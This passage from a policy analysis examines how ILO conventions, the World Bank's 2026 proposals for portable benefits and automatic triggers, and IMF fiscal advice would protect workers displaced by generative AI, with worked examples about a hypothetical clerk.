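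Two ILO meetings in 2026 supported the idea. On 17 April, delegates from 54 countries adopted what the ILO describes as its first conclusions on AI in manufacturing agreed by governments, employers and workers. IndustriALL, the global union federation for the sector, reports in *ILO adopts conclusions on artificial intelligence in the manufacturing industry* that, under the conclusions, workers must receive information and a chance to comment in good time when an AI system is likely to affect them. The conclusions are guidance, and the ILO planned to ask its executive council, the Governing Body, in November for approval to distribute them. They cover factories, while the jobs most exposed to generative AI are in offices.

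In June, the full Conference adopted the ILO's *Résolution concernant la troisième discussion récurrente sur le dialogue social* (2026). It states that social dialogue helps governments, employers and workers to anticipate and manage the effects of AI. The follow-up it calls for is modest. ILO staff are to do more research and then draft, for the Governing Body's consideration, a proposal for a meeting of experts on AI and social dialogue. Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) lists AI among Houngbo's priorities for his second term, which runs from October 2027 to September 2032.

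Employers and unions both support dialogue but want different things from it. Speaking for the International Organisation of Employers in *Making Artificial Intelligence (AI) Accessible, Inclusive and Beneficial for All*, Sako (2025) emphasised productivity and innovation and argued that access to AI must come with access to skills. *KEF chairman urges cooperative labor relations in AI transformation at ILO* (Nam, 2026) reports that Sohn Kyung-shik, who chairs South Korea's employers' federation, urged managers and workers to cooperate on introducing AI. In this kind of cooperation, the employer still makes the decision about introducing AI.

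Unions put more weight on enforceable rules and on who receives the gains. Evelyn Astor of the International Trade Union Confederation warned that AI could deepen existing risks without appropriate regulation (Scoop, *How AI Is Already Reshaping Working Conditions*). At the June Conference, the president of Singapore's union federation, NTUC (2026), called for every worker to share in the gains. Houngbo took a similar view, calling for better wages and stronger labour protections (Dawn, *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN*, 2026). The June resolution accommodates both sides by describing collective bargaining as an essential pillar of social dialogue, but also as a voluntary process with no single model for all countries.

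Houngbo cites ILO research suggesting that productivity and working conditions tend to be better where workers have a real part in introducing AI. This may be partly because well-run firms are more likely to consult their staff. He acknowledges that national and sectoral dialogue on AI is rare and mostly European, so there is little evidence from poorer countries. The June resolution describes union rights as under severe strain in many countries.

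Consultation is also limited in outsourcing. When a foreign client decides to replace a call centre with software, the local employer may be able to negotiate only the terms of dismissal. Houngbo therefore sees a growing need for dialogue across borders. Consultation seems less likely to help the young people whom a firm never hires, since they have no job and usually no union to represent them.

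### What existing standards require when AI removes a job

The main treaty on dismissal is the ILO's *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982* (No. 158). Its preamble refers to the economic difficulties and technological changes of the years before 1982, so it addresses technological job loss but not AI in particular.

Suppose a bank in Zambia, which has ratified the convention, plans to replace 40 data-entry clerks with AI. The convention requires a valid reason for dismissal, but it accepts an employer's operational needs as one, so it would allow the bank to replace the clerks. The bank must tell the workers' representatives in good time why it is planning dismissals, how many people it expects to dismiss and when. It must also consult them on ways to avoid dismissals or soften the effects, for example by finding the clerks other work, and it must notify the authorities. Each clerk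 is entitled to reasonable notice or pay instead, to severance pay or unemployment benefit, and to an appeal before an impartial body such as a labour court.

The exceptions matter for office work. A state may apply the duties to consult and notify only to dismissals above a certain size. It may also exclude people on fixed-term contracts, although it must guard against employers using such contracts to avoid the rules. If the 40 clerks were on one-year contracts, the bank might simply let the contracts expire.

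The duty to consult also starts only when the employer is already considering dismissals, and by then it may have paid for the software. Recommendation No. 166, a non-binding companion text, is closer to what Houngbo wants. It advises employers to consult as early as possible on any major change in technology that is likely to lead to dismissals.

Two ILO treaties deal with income after dismissal: the *C102 Social Security (Minimum Standards) Convention, 1952* and the *Convention concerning Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment* (1988), or Convention No. 168. The Social Protection Floors Recommendation of 2012 covers people who have never had a formal job. It appears in *Building social protection systems* (2019), a collection of the ILO's social security standards.

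| Standard | Minimum support after job loss | Whom a state must or should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Convention No. 102, unemployment part | 45% of former earnings for a typical family, for at least 13 weeks in a year | Half of all employees, or all residents of limited means |
| Convention No. 168 | 50% of former earnings, initially for at least 26 weeks | 85% of employees, or all residents of limited means |
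| Social Protection Floors Recommendation | Basic income security at a level each country sets | All residents of working age who cannot earn enough |

A clerk with a family who earned $400 a month would receive $180 a month for about three months under the ordinary minimum in Convention No. 102, or roughly $540 in total. Under Convention No. 168, she would receive $200 a month for about six months, or $1,200. Both conventions permit a short waiting period and allow less developed states to start with lower coverage.

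Social Protection and Human Rights' guide to the later treaty, *Employment Promotion and Protection Against Unemployment Convention, 1988 (No. 168)*, explains that states must also coordinate unemployment benefits with employment policy. This is essentially the link between income support and job services that Houngbo recommends for AI. Convention No. 168 also deals with people who have never qualified for unemployment insurance. A state must provide social benefits to at least three of ten groups of jobseekers. The ten groups include young people who have finished their studies and people who were previously self-employed. This requirement is one of the few international rules that could help graduates whom no firm hires because AI does the entry-level work, although a state can comply by choosing three other groups.

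The Social Protection Floors Recommendation applies to a former clerk who now sells food, because it covers working-age people who earn too little as well as those with no work. Its weakness is that each country decides what level of income is enough and how quickly to provide it.

### Which countries have ratified them

*ILO Convention C158*, a list that the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) updated in November 2024, shows 35 parties to the convention on dismissal. About 23 are outside the high-income group, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Morocco, Türkiye and Zambia. All of these joined by 2006, so none ratified in response to generative AI. The list gives São Tomé and Príncipe an accession date of 2024 but does not yet count it as a party.

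Most of the largest developing countries are not parties, including Bangladesh, China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Kenya and the Philippines, where outsourcing firms employ many of the office workers whom AI could replace, are not parties either. Brazil joined in 1995 but is no longer a party.

Convention No. 168 has far fewer parties. A reference entry, *Employment Promotion and Protection against Unemployment Convention, 1988*, lists eight as of February 2024. Albania and Brazil are the only low- or middle-income countries among them, and therefore the only such countries with a treaty duty to meet the higher standard.

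Convention No. 102 has more than 60 parties, many of them low- or middle-income countries. UNHCR's *ILO Convention C102* lists Albania and Argentina among them. Ratification does not necessarily commit a state to protecting the unemployed, because a state can ratify by accepting as few as three of the convention's nine branches of social security. A government that accepts only old-age pensions, medical care and maternity benefit has no duty under the convention to pay unemployment benefit.

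### What ratification has and has not changed

Ratification gives unions and workers a standard to cite and exposes a government to public criticism by the ILO. Joyce reports that a committee at the 2026 Conference examined 23 individual country cases and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar. Both countries ratified the ILO's convention on freedom of association in the 1950s, but decades of supervision have not secured independent unions there. Without such unions, workers can't negotiate freely over AI or other issues.

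Ratification has not created unemployment insurance in the poorest countries either. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malawi and Niger are parties to Convention No. 158, yet almost no worker in a low-income country has a legal right to unemployment benefits. The convention accepts severance pay instead, so a country can comply with it while dismissed workers still depend on their former employer having the money.

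Some countries protect workers without ratifying Convention No. 158. South Africa has not ratified it, but its Labour Relations Act of 1995 requires employers to consult before dismissing anyone for economic, technological or structural reasons. National law therefore seems to matter more than ratification. A treaty's added effect is also difficult to measure, since governments often ratify when their laws already comply.

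The ILO is now examining why more states have not ratified Convention No. 158. *Engaging in the Modernized ILO Normative System for Social Justice* (2025), a notice from the organisation's training centre, ITCILO, describes a survey of law and practice on dismissal that is due to go to the 2027 Conference and is partly meant to identify obstacles to ratification. ITCILO's *Normative Webinar* (2026) indicates that the ILO's review of its older standards has not yet reached those on employment security. Agreement will be difficult because employers' representatives have long regarded the Convention as too restrictive, while unions want more states to ratify it. A meeting of experts in 2011 did not resolve the disagreement.

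### Workers outside formal employment

The most serious objection to the ILO's programme is that many of its standards assume an employer, a contract and a payroll. In a country where only a quarter of workers are employees, a government can meet the standard in Convention No. 102 by insuring half of those employees against unemployment, which leaves seven workers in eight without cover. Convention No. 158 applies only to employees, and even those with a legal right to notice may not get it if their employer has never registered them.

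Displacement makes the problem worse. A dismissed clerk who turns to selling food for a living no longer has an employer to consult her or contribute to her insurance. Neither unemployment convention gives established vendors a claim when they lose income to new competitors like her.

The ILO proposes formalisation, which means bringing informal jobs and businesses under labour law, taxation and social insurance. Its Recommendation No. 204, from 2015, asks governments to extend social security and decent working conditions gradually to informal workers. It also asks them to prevent formal jobs from becoming informal, as happens when a company replaces a salaried agent with AI and hires her back as an unregistered freelancer to correct the AI's mistakes. The 2026 convention on platform work extends the ILO's standards to platform workers, a growing group whom many countries treat as self-employed.

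Houngbo hopes that AI can help. He points to institutions that use machine learning to find firms that evade contributions, and to software that helps labour inspectors decide which workplaces to visit. These tools work best where digital records of firms and workers already exist. They would be much less useful for finding a street vendor with no registration or bank account, and making her pay contributions could leave her worse off unless she received something in return. In his opening chapter, Houngbo lists AI's role in formalisation among the questions still largely unresolved for poorer countries.

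The June resolution suggests another route, asking governments and the ILO to help unions and employers' associations recruit and represent people in the informal economy, so that street vendors, for instance, could take part in talks on social protection. This could give informal workers a say in policy even if they have no employer to bargain with, but building such representation would take years.

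Formalisation is also slow. Informal employment has grown slightly faster than formal employment since 2014, the year before the Conference adopted Recommendation No. 204. Rapid growth in the working-age population of poorer countries could explain much of this trend, so the trend does not prove the policy has failed. But a clerk who loses her job to AI in the next few years will probably need support that reaches her while her work is still informal.

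## The World Bank's plan for portable benefits and automatic support

The World Bank wants to protect displaced workers without waiting for their work to become formal. It proposes to separate social protection from the job, so that workers keep their benefits when they change employer or have none, and to send help automatically when jobs start to disappear. The plan appears in Spotlight 5, a five-page essay in the World Development Report 2026, released on 4 August. The World Bank wrote it with AI in mind, but it is only a recommendation. The government schemes it cites as models were designed for old age, ordinary unemployment, drought or the pandemic.

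### Accounts that follow the worker

Like Houngbo, the World Bank would attach benefits such as pensions, health cover and paid leave to the worker instead of the job. It proposes individual accounts that people keep when they change employers or platforms and while they retrain. It expects workers to find it easier to leave a declining occupation if they can keep their benefits. Its main example is EjoHeza, Rwanda's voluntary savings scheme, and it also cites Chile's unemployment insurance, which combines individual accounts with a shared fund.

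The shared fund matters because a pure savings account holds only what its owner has put in. Suppose the clerk earns $400 a month and saves 5 per cent, or $20. She would need 27 months to save $540, the total she would receive under the ordinary minimum in Convention No. 102. If AI replaced her after six months, she would have $120. A shared fund pools contributions, so a fairly recent recruit can receive more than she has paid in, provided she meets the qualifying period.

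In China and India, generative AI has reduced job postings most for entry-level workers, who have had the least time to save. Savings accounts would therefore pay the least to some of the people AI is most likely to affect. The World Bank accepts that some countries may need to move towards guaranteed minimum assistance, which would not depend on past savings, but it doesn't suggest an amount.

### Enrolling informal workers in stages

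Portable accounts help only workers who have one, and in many low- and middle-income countries 60 to 80 per cent of workers are outside formal social insurance. Worldwide, 70 per cent of formal workers contribute to at least one social protection programme, compared with 37 per cent of informal workers. The World Bank wants governments to extend coverage gradually, starting where administration is strongest, with formal employees, larger firms and major platforms. The most exposed workers would be covered later.

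This order is practical because a tax office can collect contributions more easily from one large platform than from thousands of vendors. But it starts with the people who already have the most protection, so the clerk who now sells food could wait years to be included.

There is good evidence that informal workers will join a scheme if the rules suit irregular earnings. China's rural pension system has enrolled hundreds of millions of them. Costa Rica pays part of the pension contributions of self-employed people, and Thailand subsidises premiums for informal workers who join a pension scheme for people on low incomes. However, all three are pensions, which do not require anyone to decide when a self-employed person has lost her work.

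The World Bank also recommends temporary subsidies, with priority for workers at the highest risk of losing their jobs to AI. A government might, for instance, pay 80 per cent of the clerk's contributions in her first year of new work, 50 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third. The Bank wants support to shrink as a worker's new job becomes better paid or more stable, and to have a clear end date so that it does not become a permanent substitute for work. These two rules conflict if the clerk's earnings never recover, because a subsidy that depends on income would continue while one with a fixed end date would stop.

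Choosing whom to subsidise is difficult as well. Exposure scores go out of date quickly, and in poorer countries the exposed workers tend to be better off, as the figures for Senegal show. A subsidy based on AI risk alone would go largely to richer households. It would give nothing to established food sellers, who may lose customers if displaced office workers start selling food too.

### How an automatic trigger would work

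Governments usually expand support after people have lost their jobs, once ministers have noticed the problem and found the money. Under adaptive social protection, governments decide in advance which indicator to watch, how far it must move to trigger support, and what that support will be. For AI, the World Bank suggests three kinds of indicator: a sharp rise in unemployment claims within an occupation, an unusually large fall in a sector's employment, and real-time signs that firms in exposed industries are automating. It does not propose any thresholds or payments.

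In March, a hypothetical country has 50,000 registered employees in call centres and data processing. Every month, its social insurance agency counts the employees whose employers have paid contributions. Changes in this count over three months normally have a standard deviation of about 2 per cent, and the government has decided that payments start if the count falls by 6 per cent over that period. In June the count is 46,500, 7 per cent lower than in March, so payments start without a new law or a cabinet decision. The agency finds 4,000 people who have left the records since March and have not reappeared with another employer. (Firms also hired 500 new people, so the total fell by only 3,500.) It sends each of the 4,000 people $120 a month for three months through a mobile phone account, which costs $1.44 million in total.

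The main advantage is speed, because the clerk would receive money before her savings ran out. She might then look for another formal job instead of taking the first informal work available. The government has to set the money aside beforehand so that it can pay workers when the support is triggered.

The Bank's precedent is its Sahel Adaptive Social Protection Program, which links early-warning indicators to rapid cash transfers in climate shocks. This method is harder to apply to job losses from AI. A drought tends to affect most households in a district, and rain gauges and satellites can measure it even if the farmers don't appear in any official record. AI may cause one office in a city to close without affecting the firm next door, and officials can only see the job losses if the workers are registered.

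### False alarms and missed losses

The threshold determines how often the scheme pays out by mistake. Suppose the government checks 20 occupations every month, making 240 checks a year, and ordinary fluctuations follow a bell curve. A fall of more than two standard deviations, or 4 per cent in the example, would occur by chance in about 2.3 per cent of checks, or five or six times a year. With a threshold of three standard deviations, or 6 per cent, chance would set off the trigger about once in three years. Real employment figures have more extreme movements than a bell curve implies, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

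A higher threshold also misses more real losses. If AI steadily removed 1.5 per cent of call-centre jobs each quarter, the sector would lose about a sixth of its workforce in three years without a 6 per cent fall in any three-month period. A second threshold, for the total fall over two years, could catch such a decline, but by then some workers would have gone without support for more than a year.

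Requiring proof that AI caused the fall would be unwise. A call centre may cut staff because software answers the calls, because a client has moved its contract abroad, or for both reasons, and the dismissed agents need income in any case. False alarms are a problem when nobody has lost income, as could happen if a large employer filed its records late. Checking before the second payment whether each person's contributions have resumed would limit the waste.

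When firms reduce hiring, the agency's list can miss the people affected. If 30 per cent of call-centre staff leave every year and firms stop replacing them, employment falls by more than 7 per cent in a quarter without any dismissals. This activates the trigger, but the list consists of people who left by choice and omits the graduates whom the firms would otherwise have hired.

Each of the Bank's three indicators has its own weaknesses:

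| Indicator | Possible false alarm | Losses it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment claims in an occupation | A rule change or publicity campaign brings in more claims | Workers without unemployment insurance |
| Employment in a sector | Large employers file their records late | Slow declines and informal jobs |
| Firms' use of automation | Firms use AI to assist their staff | Jobs lost when a foreign client automates the work itself |

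The third indicator could give the earliest warning, but it could also be the least reliable. The World Bank surveyed formal firms in six developing countries and found that about one in five small firms already used AI chatbots, mostly in shallow ways such as searching for information, writing and translating. A trigger based on adoption alone could therefore set off payments in many sectors where no one had lost a job.

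The lack of timely data on informal work is harder to fix than a badly chosen threshold. More than half of countries have no unemployment benefit scheme, so they have no claims to count. Payroll records leave out informal workers. Labour force surveys include them, but take months to produce results and would classify the food seller as employed. Large losses could therefore go unnoticed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum, 2025), a background paper for the UN Development Programme, cites research on Chile in which automation affected informal employees three times as much as formal ones after the pandemic. That research concerned earlier forms of automation, so the ratio may not hold for generative AI.

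The World Bank suggests that AI could analyse vacancies, platform records and administrative data to detect displacement months before household surveys do. This is plausible for office and platform work, which leaves digital traces, but much less so for work such as running a market stall. The research the Bank cites, by Aiken and colleagues, is about when algorithms target social assistance better than surveys do, not about detecting job losses. Governments would probably need to supplement the trigger with short, frequent phone surveys of informal workers, and let people apply for help even when no indicator has crossed its threshold.

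### One package, with AI in its delivery

The World Bank proposes giving displaced workers a single package of short-term income support, fast training in skills that employers want and direct help in finding a job. A dismissed call-centre agent, for example, would not have to visit three agencies to get help. The Bank wants the package to move people into new roles and sectors without making it easier to leave the labour market.

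This depends on there being jobs to move into. The Bank expects 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets to reach working age over the next decade, but it expects those economies to create only about 420 million jobs. With so few jobs, a placement officer who finds the clerk a vacancy may just be moving her ahead of another applicant. Income support would still help her, but three months of it may not be enough.

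To deliver such packages, governments need to know who people are, what they earn and how to pay them. The World Bank points to Brazil's Cadastro Único, a single register that connects households to several programmes, and to Kenya's M-PESA, a mobile money network through which the state can pay people who live far from a bank. Neither was a response to AI. The Bank would add AI tools to systems like these to improve targeting, speed up payments and find workers officials now overlook.

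The evidence that AI improves targeting is mixed. The World Bank reports that an AI system using mobile phone data in Bangladesh identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did. Sudden job loss could be even harder to detect, because a clerk who lost her salary last week may still use her phone much as before. Digital systems in several African countries have also shut people out. Remote communities without network coverage lost access to benefits, some registration platforms defaulted to English, and algorithmic errors went uncorrected. The Bank therefore wants AI to help officials identify problems sooner, while rules and human judgement keep the system fair. An official would have to have the power to reverse the decision when an algorithm wrongly rejects a worker.

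Governments could start with their own staff. The public sector accounts for 15 to 30 per cent of formal employment in many of these economies, and much of its work consists of data entry, record-keeping and routine checks. The World Bank gives the example of a tax officer who, with retraining and a new job description, moves into audit analysis after software takes over the data entry. It also wants public contracts to include redeployment requirements for contractors' staff when AI changes their work, because these workers usually lack civil servants' benefits. A finance ministry already has payroll records for its own employees, so it could test a trigger for automatic support on them more easily than on any other group.

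### Who would pay

The World Bank calls the cost of expanding social protection "real but manageable", but does not give a total for its plan. The largest source of funding it suggests is existing subsidies for fossil fuels, agriculture and fisheries, which it puts at 8 per cent of GDP worldwide. It argues that redirecting even part of this money, and broadening progressive taxes, would make the expansion much easier to fund.

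The 8 per cent figure overstates how much money governments could redirect. It comes from *Detox Development* (2023), a World Bank study by Damania and colleagues, and consists mostly of implicit subsidies, such as the pollution damage that fuel prices leave out. A government can raise revenue by taxing pollution, but implicit subsidies are not existing spending that it can redirect. The figure is also global, so it doesn't show how much any particular poor country could redirect. Cutting explicit subsidies could free money, but it would raise fuel or fertiliser prices for some of the informal workers the plan aims to protect. Governments would probably have to start paying the new benefits before they cut the subsidies.

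The Bank also proposes a fee on platforms and large firms that gain from AI. It would tie the fee to reskilling, so the money might not pay for income support. The fee would also be hard to collect when the gains arise abroad. If an American insurer replaces a Kenyan call centre with software, the insurer and its software supplier benefit, while the call centre, which the Kenyan government can tax, loses a client.

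Where domestic money falls short, the World Bank suggests using concessional finance (grants or below-market loans) for start-up costs and gradually replacing it with domestic revenue. Such finance suits registers and payment systems, which need a large initial investment. Benefits are a recurring cost, so a government that borrows to pay them would still need to find the tax revenue later.

Since budgets are tight, the Bank wants governments to begin with digital registers, basic portable accounts for informal workers and the data systems needed to trigger support automatically. It expects resistance from employers, officials who run existing programmes and firms that now receive subsidies.

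### The dispute over separating protection from jobs

The central idea, protection that does not depend on employment, is older than generative AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2019*, on the changing nature of work, also proposed it. The report started from the problem of informality, which a World Bank blog post written during its preparation put at around 80 per cent of labour markets in developing countries. In *Reimagining Social Protection*, the Bank's Michal Rutkowski argued that because efforts to reduce informality had made so little progress, most people would be better off with protection that did not depend on their work situation. The options he discussed ranged from a means-tested minimum income to a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone.

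World Bank slides on a related white paper show how such a system might fit together in four layers. The lowest is a guaranteed minimum funded from the broadest possible tax base. The layers above it are compulsory saving financed by individuals, saving encouraged by state incentives, and purely voluntary saving. No layer's label includes employers' contributions. The white paper appears to be *Protecting All* (2019), by Packard and colleagues, which Spotlight 5 cites in discussing a guaranteed minimum.

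Unions objected to this omission. In its response, also titled *World Development Report 2019*, the ITUC argued that the plan would release firms from contributing to their workers' protection and shift the cost to the state. The state would rely heavily on value added tax, which takes a larger share of income from poorer households because they spend more of what they earn. The ITUC added that some platform companies already classify employees as self-employed, and that state benefits could subsidise firms that pay poverty wages. It had also complained that a draft of the Bank's report did not examine ways to encourage formal employment.

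On 12 October, the day the report appeared, the ILO (2018) questioned the Bank's combination of weaker labour rules and low benefits. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank's vision of work leaves it isolated from the international community* (2018), the ILO warned that deregulated labour markets with only minimal assistance and insurance "would have high human and economic costs". Devex's *Civil society slams flagship World Bank report on the future of work* also reports that the Bank called for more social protection while suggesting that labour regulation might need to become more flexible and labour costs lower. In *For a Future of Work with Dignity*, Anner, Pons-Vignon and Rani (2019) similarly argued that the Bank treated universal coverage as a prelude to deregulation.

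The IMF's *A new social contract* (2018), the online version of Rutkowski's article, was published that December and is the closest thing to a reply. He argued that policy should be more neutral about where and how people work. Governments would first guarantee basic protection, and people could then add to it through progressively subsidised programmes. He also presented the Bank as a partner of the ILO in promoting universal social protection. A guaranteed minimum would meet part of the ILO's objection if it were high enough, but it would leave open how much employers should pay.

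AI makes that question more pressing. Suppose the clerk's employer pays her $400 a month plus a contribution of $60, and software that could do her work costs $430. The software is cheaper than the clerk, but she would be cheaper without the contribution. The World Bank reasons this way in the 2026 report when it advises governments against taxes and regulations that make AI more attractive than hiring. But the price of AI has been falling. If the contribution is removed and the software later costs $300, the employer will replace her anyway, after a period in which nobody paid into her insurance.

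The evidence for the Bank's position is inconclusive. The ITUC pointed out that, according to data in the Bank's 2019 report, the cost of starting a business had fallen sharply since 2005 while informality had hardly changed. This weakens the claim that lighter regulation brings workers into formal jobs, although start-up costs are not the same as payroll contributions. The Bretton Woods Project also noted that the Bank's 2013 report had found that labour regulations have little or no effect on employment.

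The case for tax-financed protection is strong for the former clerk, who has no employer. A government can add a tax-financed minimum for people like her and still require her former colleagues' employers to contribute, as long as the minimum is not so generous that firms gain by leaving workers unregistered. Egana-delSol and Vargas-Faulbaum lean towards this combination, recommending both formalising labour markets and using AI to deliver social protection.

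In 2026 the World Bank asks somewhat more of employers than its critics said it did in 2018. Besides the fee for reskilling, it suggests that large firms and platforms give workers early notice of plans to automate, retrain them internally and help them find other jobs. It presents these measures partly as voluntary, whereas Convention No. 158 makes notice of dismissal a legal duty in the countries that have ratified it. The Bank still wants governments to reform regulations that raise the cost of hiring and firing, so its disagreement with the unions remains.

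### The plan's place in the report and in Bank lending

The World Development Report's main guide to priorities is the AI policy matrix, in the chapter on how governments can enable the use of AI. It covers infrastructure, data, computing, the business environment, innovation and skills. It includes subsidised retraining for vulnerable workers, but not income support, portable accounts or automatic triggers for support. The overview's summary table of what governments should do also omits all three.

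The stated reason is that the chapter deals with helping firms and workers to use and build AI. The World Bank lists protection for displaced workers among three agendas "not covered by this chapter" that could determine whether its recommendations succeed. It refers readers to the five-page spotlight for worker protection, and to full chapters for the other two agendas, governments' own use of AI and the rules that govern AI.

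This is consistent with the Bank's view that poorer economies are less likely to suffer large-scale job losses and should concentrate on using AI. But it is hard to reconcile with the Bank's warning in the spotlight that protection systems take years to build and cost far less before a shock than during one. A finance ministry that took its priorities from the matrix would see no reason to start building them.

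Spotlight 5 does not name any World Bank loan for workers displaced by AI. A government that wanted to act on the plan could still seek an ordinary social protection loan for the registers and payment systems, because these would also be useful in a drought or recession. The government would have to design the trigger for job losses, including its thresholds and payments, largely without a tested model.

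## The International Monetary Fund's advice on taxes, public spending and skills

The World Bank's plan leaves finance ministries to find the money, and the IMF helps decide how much governments that borrow from it can spend. IMF economists have published advice on AI and work since January 2024. They advise governments to tax income from capital more effectively, support more of the people who lose their jobs and train workers in new skills, but they advise against a special tax on AI. Most of this advice appears in staff papers, which the IMF publishes to encourage debate and which do not commit its management or member governments.

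### Jobs that AI complements and jobs it replaces

The IMF paper *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, 2024) divides jobs exposed to AI by their complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to help the worker instead of taking over the job. This depends on factors such as how much harm a mistake could do. A judge and a data-entry clerk both work mainly with text, and AI could do many of their tasks. But few societies would let software sentence people unsupervised, so the judge's job has high complementarity, while the clerk's has low.

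Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* that 60 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging markets and worldwide, and 28 per cent in low-income countries. The ILO's estimate of one worker in four is not directly comparable because it uses a different measure of exposure.

The IMF's estimate of the share of jobs with high exposure and low complementarity, like other measures of exposure, is not a forecast of job losses, though commentators sometimes treat it as one. IPS's *AI Will Destabilize Jobs, the Middle Class and the Welfare State* (2026), an opinion article by the former ILO director Isabel Ortiz and the software engineer Bill Shoulder, describes 18 per cent of jobs in low-income countries as "lost to AI". That figure appears to be the IMF's estimate.

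### Advice for countries at different levels of readiness

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index ranks countries by how ready they are to adopt AI. It covers four areas: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. "Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work", an IMF paper by Cazzaniga and colleagues, advised advanced economies and the more developed emerging markets to update regulation, help workers change jobs and protect those who lose out. It advised other emerging and developing economies to put digital infrastructure and digital skills first.

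This order makes sense if the main risk for poorer countries is missing the gains from AI. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) offers some support for that view. It estimates that time savings from AI are already worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. It also finds that few people in developing economies use AI outside a small professional group, and that not having English as an official language is one obstacle.

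Low local use of AI does not protect workers whose foreign clients automate the work, and Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler expect that losses may come before gains. A government could raise its AI preparedness score by extending broadband without creating any benefit for clerks who lose their jobs.

### Income support in the 2024 fiscal paper

Generative AI was too new in 2024 to provide much evidence on how benefits help the people it displaces. Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, therefore studied the effects of industrial robots on American local labour markets between 2000 and 2007. In states with more generous unemployment insurance, the fall in wages caused by robots was about two-thirds smaller, possibly because people had time to find jobs that suited their skills. More generous insurance made no difference to robots' effect on employment.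 One extra robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, but most of this increase disappeared where cash assistance for poor families was more generous.

All American states had unemployment insurance, so these comparisons are better evidence for making an existing scheme more generous than for creating one. Brollo and colleagues argue that insurance could help people more in poorer countries, where they have less saved and find it harder to borrow.

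They also simulated an advanced economy in which automation cuts employment in one sector by 20 per cent over about 15 years. A permanent increase in unemployment benefit protected people's spending but discouraged them from looking for work. A temporary increase, applied only while unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above its normal rate, did better. It raises the benefit by 0.6 per cent of the former wage for each percentage point of extra unemployment. If unemployment rose from a normal rate of 5 per cent to 8 per cent, a benefit of 45 per cent of the former wage would become 46.8 per cent, so a clerk who had earned $400 a month would receive $187 instead of $180.

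Like the World Bank's trigger, this rule needs no new decision by ministers. However, it depends on the unemployment rate, which may hardly rise where displaced workers take informal work.

In a separate simulation of poorer economies, a large package of benefits and job programmes that started after two and a half years worked much better than a smaller one whose job programmes started after five. The packages differed in both size and speed, so the result does not show which matters more.

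The fiscal paper recommends covering the self-employed, making benefits portable and considering wage insurance, a temporary top-up for people who take a lower-paid job. For example, if the clerk went from earning $400 a month to $250 in a new formal job, a scheme that covered half the loss would pay her $75 a month. This would be hard to do if she sold food instead, because no employer would report her earnings. For informal workers, Brollo and colleagues rely on social assistance, which governments could expand with digital registration and payments. They considered an unconditional payment to everyone too expensive for the scale of job losses in 2024, but advised governments to think about how they would deliver one if AI made much human work unnecessary.

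### The case for and against taxing AI

Brollo and colleagues advise against a special tax on AI for economic and practical reasons. The usual economic objection is that firms would avoid useful technology, which would leave less income to share. In practice, officials would have to decide which software replaces workers and which assists them, firms would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax, and AI can run on computers in another country.

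The main argument for a tax on automation is that firms don't bear the full cost of dismissing people. Workers lose income and the public pays for their benefits and retraining, so firms may automate faster than is good for society. In the IMF simulations, a temporary tax on automation that paid for unemployment benefits improved welfare when moving workers into new jobs was very costly, but reduced it when the cost was modest. One study that Brollo and colleagues cite estimates that the best tax on robots is between 1 and 3.7 per cent of their price.

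"Broadening the Gains from Generative AI: The Role of Fiscal Policies", published by the IMF in June 2024, accepts that the case for a tax on AI grows stronger if AI disrupts work more than past automation did. AI has improved enormously since then, so the paper's severe scenario now deserves more weight. The practical objections to a tax remain, and they are especially serious for a country that buys its AI from abroad. The IMF has continued to oppose blunt "robot taxes" in 2026, whereas the ILO has neither endorsed nor rejected them.

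### How tax rules can favour software over a worker

Taxes already influence whether firms use people or machines. Suppose a firm has three years of routine correspondence to handle. A clerk would earn $14,400 over that time, and software that does the work equally well would cost $15,000, so the clerk is cheaper before tax. The firm pays a 25 per cent tax on profits, and the table shows what each option costs after tax, ignoring interest.

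| Tax rules | Clerk | Software | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm deducts the full cost of either option from its profits | $10,800 | $11,250 | Clerk |
| The firm may deduct 130% of the software's price | $10,800 | $10,125 | Software |
| Full deduction, but the firm pays a 15% social insurance contribution on wages | $12,420 | $11,250 | Software |
| The same contribution, but the firm may deduct only half the software's price | $12,420 | $13,125 | Clerk |

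In the second case, the tax incentive leads the firm to replace the clerk even though employing her is the cheaper way to do the work. Brollo and colleagues advise governments to reconsider such incentives. They found that Germany, Singapore and the United States, among others, taxed investment in software and computer hardware more lightly than investment in buildings.

Most countries, and especially developing ones, did the reverse. This can discourage firms from replacing people, as in the last row of the table. Brollo and colleagues warn that it can also hold back useful investment, particularly if AI causes little disruption. Their advice therefore points towards lighter taxes on software for many poorer countries. This could speed up displacement if AI mostly replaces workers there, as Garg and colleagues' assessment of tasks suggests.

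The comparison with buildings also leaves out taxes on wages. If the firm in the last row could deduct 90 per cent of the software's price, the software would cost $11,625 and would again be cheaper than the clerk, even though the profit tax would still treat it less favourably than her wages. The IMF's data cover software that firms bought between 2017 and 2022, but many firms now pay for AI by subscription or by use and can often deduct the cost immediately, as they do with wages. Like cuts in payroll contributions, changes to deduction rules will matter less as AI gets cheaper.

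### Taxes on capital income

Brollo and colleagues want governments to collect more tax from profits, dividends, interest and gains on assets instead of taxing AI. These taxes would protect revenue if AI shifts income from wages to profits, and they would fall mainly on the rich. In European countries, the top tenth of recipients get 60 to 95 per cent of capital income, while the top tenth of earners get 20 to 30 per cent of labour income.

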